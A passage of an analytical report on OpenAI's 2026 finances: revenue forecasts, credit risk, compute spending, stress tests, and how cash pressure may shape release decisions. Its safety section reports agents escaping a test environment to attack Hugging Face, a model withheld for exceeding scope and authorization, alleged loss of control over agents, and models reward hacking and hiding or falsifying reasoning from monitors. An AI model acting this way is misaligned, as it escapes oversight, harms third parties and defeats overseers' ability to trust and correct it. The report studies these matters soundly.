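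HSBC expected OpenAI to pay $206.8 billion in cloud rent in 2030 on revenue of $213.6 billion, according to Longport's *Tech giants are frantically issuing bonds, is OpenAI next?*. That would leave only about $7 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. OpenAI's own forecast at the time showed a $38 billion surplus for 2030.

### Which of HSBC's assumptions are out of date

The funding assumptions are the most outdated. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would cut HSBC's estimate of the company's shortfall to about $100 billion if HSBC had already counted $17.5 billion from Nvidia (own calculation). But OpenAI has also agreed to buy more computing since then, including another $100 billion from Amazon.

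HSBC forecast slightly more revenue for 2030 than OpenAI, which then expected about $200 billion. They differed mainly on costs, and OpenAI has since moved toward HSBC's view by raising its compute forecast.

The share of users who pay has not yet risen much. HSBC calculated that doubling it from 10 to 20 percent could add $194 billion in revenue, almost enough to close the gap if serving those customers cost nothing extra. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so the share was probably around 8 or 9 percent (own calculation). Businesses have contributed more of the recent growth than one would expect from HSBC's focus on subscribers.

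### What lenders and rating agencies think

The major rating agencies have not rated OpenAI, but S&P Global Ratings has assessed its credit risk indirectly. In July 2026, S&P cut the rating of Oracle, the supplier most exposed to OpenAI, to one notch above junk and called OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Moody's had warned in 2025 about Oracle's dependence on a few large AI customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle's AI deals bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025).

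S&P thinks the company can pay its suppliers and raise money only if the AI boom continues and OpenAI's models remain market leaders, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit*. The second condition already looks doubtful, at least commercially, because Anthropic's revenue has exceeded OpenAI's for two quarters.

OpenAI's bankers at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs have lobbied credit rating agencies to give OpenAI and Anthropic investment-grade ratings once they go public, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. An investment-grade rating means that the agency considers default unlikely. The article compares the pressure to the years before 2008, when agencies gave good ratings to bad mortgage debt. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, adds that the bankers want the ratings quickly.

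OpenAI seems unlikely to get an investment-grade credit rating soon. In October, AIR Platforms, a start-up that uses AI to rate borrowers, rated OpenAI below investment grade and Anthropic above that threshold, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). A small start-up's opinion is weak evidence by itself. But the investment firm Blackstone, which helped finance Anthropic's chips, told its investors that Anthropic could end up below investment grade, as EconoTimes' *FT* (2026) reports. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and has much smaller losses than OpenAI, so it would be odd for OpenAI to get a better rating.

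Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, is more optimistic about borrowing in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It found that lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's computing program, which Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion that the chip designer Broadcom partly guaranteed, but wanted 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion that had no guarantee and ranked behind the rest for repayment. Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity this way through 2028, for OpenAI and others.

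This is good evidence that OpenAI can get data centers built, but such loans pay for chips and buildings, and OpenAI still has to find the cash for salaries, marketing and data center rent. Its partners may also have less cash to spare than in the past. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 across the six largest data center operators, which include Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

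### How a profitable model can belong to a loss-making company

Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argue that each AI model earns back its development cost, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that Amodei's example assumes each model earns twice its training cost.

Suppose each model does earn that much, after inference costs, in the year after its training. Each new model costs three times as much to train as the last until year 4, when the cost stops rising.

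| Billions of dollars (own calculation) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned by last year's model | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Spent on training the next model | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Company's result | −1 | −1 | −3 | +9 |

Every model is a success, yet the company loses money for three years, and its loss grows. In general:

company's result = (return on the last model − growth in training cost) × cost of the last model

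Here, each model returns twice what it cost to train. If training costs triple from one model to the next, the company loses as much each year as the last model cost to train. It breaks even once training costs only double. But if a model returns less than it cost to train, the company loses money even when training costs stop growing.

Epoch AI tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) counts all of OpenAI's sales in those four months because GPT-5's sales could not be separated from the rest.

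| Billions of dollars, estimates | GPT-5 period |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Staff, marketing and administration, without research | 1.7 |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | 5 |

The return was therefore about 0.4, not 2. OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked later, suggest that gross profit and research spending were both higher than Epoch AI estimated. Adjusting for the accounts gives a gross profit of about $2.6 billion and research spending of about $6.4 billion, which is still a return of 0.4 (own calculation).

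GPT-5 would have needed about ten months at the same rate of profit to earn back the $5 billion (own calculation). It lasted four months because rivals were catching up, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Some of the research will have helped later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates that model's cost a little. Sevilla and colleagues still think it very possible that AI companies will become profitable. Epoch AI discloses that it does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company reviewed the analysis.

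### Does OpenAI lose money on its customers?

Zitron, who obtained the 2025 accounts, has repeatedly argued that OpenAI loses money on a typical customer. The newsletter Obsolete disputes this. It explains that a company that makes money on each customer can eventually pay off a large fixed cost by growing, while one that loses money on each customer only runs out of cash sooner as it grows.

Obsolete seems to be right on the narrow point about paying customers. OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on inference for them in 2025, according to reporting that Sevilla and colleagues cite, and had $13.1 billion in revenue, which leaves about 66 percent of revenue after inference (own calculation). Free users cost nearly as much to serve as paying ones and brought in almost nothing.

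Zitron now argues that training costs should count too, according to Obsolete. Training costs don't belong in a gross margin, but OpenAI has to keep paying them to hold on to its customers.

### Could OpenAI stop losing money by training less?

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the losses come from the rapid growth of compute. If a company spends half its revenue on inference for customers, the other half can pay for an equal amount of research compute, and the company breaks even on compute. But suppose it will need three times as much compute next year, half of it for customers, and wants to spend as much on research now as it will on customers then. Research alone would take 1.5 times its current compute. By this argument, the losses end once growth slows.

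OpenAI would need a higher gross margin than the essay's 50 percent, because it spends about two thirds of its compute budget on training. At that split, revenue covers compute only if the gross margin reaches about 67 percent. The July presentation's figures of $840 billion in revenue and $856 billion in compute and infrastructure imply an average margin of about 66 percent over the five years, assuming the same split (own calculation). OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33 percent in 2025, so the plan requires either a much higher margin or a smaller share of compute spending on training.

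Even where its rental contracts let OpenAI save money by training less, doing so would give Anthropic and Google an opening if they didn't cut back too. The argument that OpenAI could reduce its cash burn this way is strongest if all the leading companies slow down together, for example because larger training runs stop producing much better models. But open-weight models would probably then catch up and push prices down.

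### How long fast growth can last

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. The Information once called $85 billion in combined 2027 revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic an optimistic projection. The two companies will probably reach that amount in 2026 if OpenAI meets its December forecast and Anthropic sells as much in the fourth quarter as in the third (own calculation).

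The plan in the July presentation requires average growth of 77 percent a year, far less than OpenAI has managed recently. As the industry matures, growth might slow from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50 percent, then to 20 to 30 percent, according to You and Bye. The table applies this pattern to OpenAI, using 25 percent for the last stage.

| Revenue, billions of dollars (own calculation) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
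|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows after one more tripling | 36 | 108 | 216 | 324 | 405 |
| Growth slows to a doubling in 2027 | 36 | 72 | 108 | 135 | 169 |

OpenAI would beat its $350 billion target in the first case and miss it by more than half in the second, so much depends on 2027. Its newer forecast of $105 billion for that year is nearly a tripling, but flat sales in October and November make the second case more plausible than it looked in August.

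You and Bye are undecided whether the growth in 2026 was a single jump, when AI agents became good enough at programming for companies to pay a lot for them, or the first of several, as agents take on larger projects and other office work. In the second case, each improvement would bring in new spending, and past growth would be a better guide to the future.

Citigroup seems to lean optimistic. It expects an AI market of more than $4.2 trillion in 2030, with about $1.9 trillion coming from businesses, according to Zawya's *Citigroup lifts AI market view to over $4trln on enterprise adoption*. OpenAI's $350 billion would be only about 8 percent of the total market (own calculation). But You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning less than $200 billion a year in the summer of 2026, so Citigroup either expects enormous growth or uses a much broader definition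 of the market.

Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?* reports that Walmart and Uber have already curtailed their use of AI because of its cost. Two companies are weak evidence of a trend, though the flat sales are consistent with one. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that customers' total spending has to keep rising for AI companies to make a profit, even as each task gets cheaper.

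### Falling prices and close rivals

Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* makes the sharpest case against OpenAI. It argues that models are becoming a commodity, like the steel bars in concrete, which buyers choose mainly by price. The Chinese model Qwen 3.5-35B matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests at a thirtieth of the input price. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 percent to 33 percent in 2025.

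Some companies had moved tasks to cheaper Chinese models before OpenAI cut its prices in summer 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

Anthropic is the best counterexample. It sells expensive models to the business customers who have the most reason to look for cheaper ones, and it nearly broke even in the third quarter. So buyers will still pay extra for the best model, at least for difficult work. This only partly helps OpenAI, because a company with the second-best model may earn much less.

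OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue has shrunk, but its cash burn per dollar of revenue has risen. The cash burn matters more because OpenAI has to keep raising money to pay its bills.

### Did OpenAI buy too much computing power?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei complained in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks, and most people took him to mean OpenAI. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim sides with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, arguing that Anthropic will suffer for having underestimated demand.

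Events since then partly support each of them. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so Anthropic evidently wanted more capacity. But Anthropic has also grown faster than OpenAI while spending much less on compute relative to revenue. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about 59 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's plan averages $1.02 per dollar (own calculation).

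Buying early is also risky because chips age. Epoch AI attributes 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center to servers. The investor Michael Burry expected chip rental prices to keep falling after their drop in November. If he is right, rivals that sign later will get newer chips for less while OpenAI is still paying under its older leases. But CoreWeave got high prices for its older chips in August, which suggests that chips stay useful for some time after better ones appear.

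### Comparison with Uber

Investors have often paid for years of losses at fast-growing companies. Uber, the usual example, accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023, according to Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would lose $32.5 billion in just over seven months (own calculation).

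OpenAI is also growing much faster than most companies that investors have supported in this way, so the size of its losses alone doesn't mean that the plan will fail. The more important difference is that OpenAI's spending buys it less protection from later competition than Uber's did. Uber spent heavily to attract drivers and passengers, and could raise fares once it had them. OpenAI has to replace its main product every few months, and a developer can switch to another company's model fairly easily.

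### What happens if revenue falls short

The July presentation projects revenue of $804 billion for 2027 to 2030, so each 1 percent shortfall costs OpenAI about $8 billion. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Its last row uses HSBC's forecast of OpenAI's 2030 revenue and assumes steady growth from $36 billion in 2026.

| 2026 to 2030, billions of dollars (own calculation) | Revenue, 2027 to 2030 | Cash burn |
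|---|---|---|
| July presentation | 804 | 278 |
| Compute 10 percent lower | 804 | 192 |
| Revenue 20 percent lower, costs unchanged | 643 | 439 |
| Revenue 20 percent lower, cost cuts recover half the loss | 643 | 358 |
| Revenue 20 percent lower, compute 10 percent lower | 643 | 353 |
| HSBC's revenue for 2030, costs unchanged | 494 | 588 |

If revenue were 20 percent below plan and costs didn't change, OpenAI would have to raise $317 billion on top of the March round, twice the $156 billion it needs under the plan. To keep the burn at $278 billion instead, it would have to cut compute spending by $161 billion, or 19 percent. The investment firm Bernstein counts $614 billion in known computing contracts through 2030. If OpenAI can't get out of those, it would have to cut the rest of its compute budget by two thirds (own calculation).

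The test treats revenue and compute as independent, but revenue depends on compute. With less compute, OpenAI would serve fewer customers or train weaker models, so a 10 percent cut in compute would save less than $86 billion after accounting for lost revenue. The test also ignores interest on the extra borrowing and the timing of the shortfall. A shortfall in 2027 would be worse than one in 2030, because it would lower the starting point for every later year and come just when OpenAI needs to raise money.

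How much a revenue shortfall adds to the burn also depends on its cause. If customers use OpenAI's models less, inference costs should fall too. At the gross margins OpenAI forecast in early 2026, $161 billion less revenue would reduce those costs by $53 billion to $77 billion (own calculation), provided OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the idle chips. It would then need only modest further cuts to offset half the lost revenue. But if customers use the models as much as planned and pay 20 percent less because of competition, OpenAI has to run just as many chips, and the burn rises to $439 billion unless it cuts other spending.

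## What the need for money means for OpenAI's safety decisions

OpenAI could also miss its revenue plan by deciding that a new model is too dangerous to sell. The plan depends on a steady supply of better models, but safety testing can delay a release, and the results can lead OpenAI to restrict what customers may do with the model or not release it at all. OpenAI has to keep paying for chips and staff in the meantime.

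### What a delay would cost

A pessimistic estimate assumes that a three-month delay pushes back the whole revenue plan, so that OpenAI earns in April what it expected to earn in January and stays three months behind through 2030. Revenue in the July presentation grows by an average of 77 percent a year, so:

revenue after the delay = planned revenue ÷ 1.77^(1/4) ≈ 0.87 × planned revenue

Sales in each later year would be about 13 percent below plan, and OpenAI would lose roughly $107 billion of the $804 billion in sales it expects for 2027 to 2030 (own calculation). If sales grow 92 percent a year for three years and then 38 percent, it would lose about $95 billion, because being three months behind reduces sales less when growth is slow. OpenAI would also save some money on inference.

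One delayed model would probably cost far less, since customers would keep paying for the existing ones.

| Own calculation | Revenue lost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales stay flat for one quarter, then catch up fully | 1.9 |
| Sales fall steadily to 20 percent below target over two months | 1 |
| The whole plan runs three months late, 2027 to 2030 | 107 |
| Sales stay 20 percent below plan, 2027 to 2030 | 161 |

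The first row starts from annualized revenue of $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, which would otherwise have grown to $14.4 billion. The second row is roughly what happened in October and November 2026, after OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed other causes, so holding back the model accounts for at most part of that $1 billion. The loss becomes large only if the customers OpenAI fails to win during a delay never sign up later.

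Delaying a model release also costs OpenAI less when it has no spare chips. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). It could not have served many more Pro subscribers even if it had released another model that month.

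### Who can stop a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose this structure, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

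The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition that has criticized the restructuring, welcomes this rule as a critical requirement.

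The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, must not be on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board. The other nine foundation directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company. They include two finance executives who joined in July.

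The California agreement also gives the committee an effective right to approve OpenAI's safety and security actions in developing and releasing models. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Models with "Critical" capabilities also require safeguards during development. OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since August 2026.

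The foundation can stop a model from going on sale. Investors have no comparable say over a release, but OpenAI has to raise about $156 billion by the end of 2030, and they can refuse to provide it. If the foundation blocks a release, it can't make anyone cover the lost revenue.

The conditions also seem to do little about spending. A 20-year data center lease looks like an ordinary business decision, in which directors may consider shareholders' interests. Yet it adds to the bills OpenAI must pay, which makes it harder to delay a model later. OpenAI will often have signed such contracts years before the committee reviews the model. Personal interests can complicate these decisions too. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares.

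It is unclear whether the foundation would overrule the company if a lot of money was at stake. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has since held back models, but the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the best-known case to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. That case is therefore little evidence of what the committee would do in a dispute.

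### What OpenAI did in 2026

In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Two weeks of all OpenAI's training would cost about $1.2 billion at the spending rate it planned in February (own calculation). The direct cost of the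 pause was probably lower, since it covered only some of the training and OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing as running the models being monitored. If OpenAI spent $100 billion on running monitored models, monitoring would add about $20 billion (own calculation). OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the July presentation, so the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure may not include its full cost.

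OpenAI released Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies it as the company's first model with critical hacking abilities. OpenAI initially let only trusted testers use the strongest of these abilities and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Revenue grew 49 percent that quarter despite the delay and restrictions.

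On September 28, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Customers waited about seven weeks for the next version, GPT-6.2.

This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue to fix a safety problem. But a model that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, especially for companies that want to give agents access to their files and accounts. A harder test would be a model that customers like but that mainly endangers other people.

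### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026). More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at the companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

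The sources say these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at cheating to get a reward. Researchers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe, and OpenAI may need longer to decide whether to release it.

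An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These might involve measures like those in OpenAI's recent publications. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, began working inside the company in November to assess its models and safeguards.

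Keeping the best models internal would hurt the revenue plan much more than a delay would. OpenAI would still pay to train them, and training probably takes about two thirds of its compute budget, but it could not sell access to them in the usual way. It could use them for its own research or build them into products for business and science, an option Mills mentions. It would still need to control them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI had not released.

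Researchers and other employees also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. These employees know the executives and the models well, but their prediction doesn't show that OpenAI has decided to release an unsafe model for money. Anthropic faces the same internal debate even though its finances are much stronger, so competition between the two companies probably matters at least as much as OpenAI's deficit.

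### How commercial pressure could weaken caution

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its written policy in April 2025 so that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This makes some sense, because holding back does less good when the same danger is already on the market. But if every company had this rule, a release by the least careful one would allow all the others to release similar models.

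A company that refuses business on safety grounds can also lose it to a competitor. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over how they could be used. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

Customers also push for looser safeguards. Anthropic made its models interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often after users complained about refusals. This may have been an improvement, since many of the blocked questions were legitimate, but a company can measure complaints more easily than the harm its safeguards prevent.

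In November 2026, California sued the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI had raised $122 billion a few months before the attack, so the claims, even if true, don't show that it cut corners because it was short of cash.

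*OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. Several senior safety staff left in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Reorganizations and departures can have many causes. The Axios article also quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom calling the August pause a legitimate effort.

### Why revenue could also help

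OpenAI needs money for safety too. Monitoring, secure testing environments and alignment research all take chips and skilled people, and a company with growing sales can afford more of them. It can also wait longer before releasing a model.

An unsafe release could cost OpenAI more than a delay. A 9 percent fall from a valuation of $1.25 trillion would cost shareholders about $112 billion, slightly more than the revenue lost if the whole plan ran three months late (own calculation). The comparison understates the case for waiting, because much of the lost revenue would have gone toward costs. A serious accident could also bring fines, lawsuits or a court order to stop testing, and would make it harder to raise the remaining $156 billion.

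Altman told Bloomberg that the shift toward safety would have a cost but be worth it (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. He also said he postponed the stock market listing for safety reasons. These statements fit OpenAI's decisions in August and September, but they can't show what it would do if it were running out of money.

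OpenAI's own interest in avoiding accidents has limits. If a model helped criminals attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear much of the damage, while OpenAI would keep the revenue from releasing it early. A company close to bankruptcy has even less reason to be careful. Its shareholders will lose nearly everything if it waits and fails, so they may prefer a risky release that could save it.

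OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes shared safety limits for AI developers. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. A joint pause would remove much of that risk, but OpenAI would still owe rent on its data centers and would probably run short of cash sooner than Anthropic.

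The pressure is likely to be strongest in late 2027 if sales are still below plan. OpenAI would then have to raise a large sum within months, perhaps while a finished model was waiting for the safety committee's approval.
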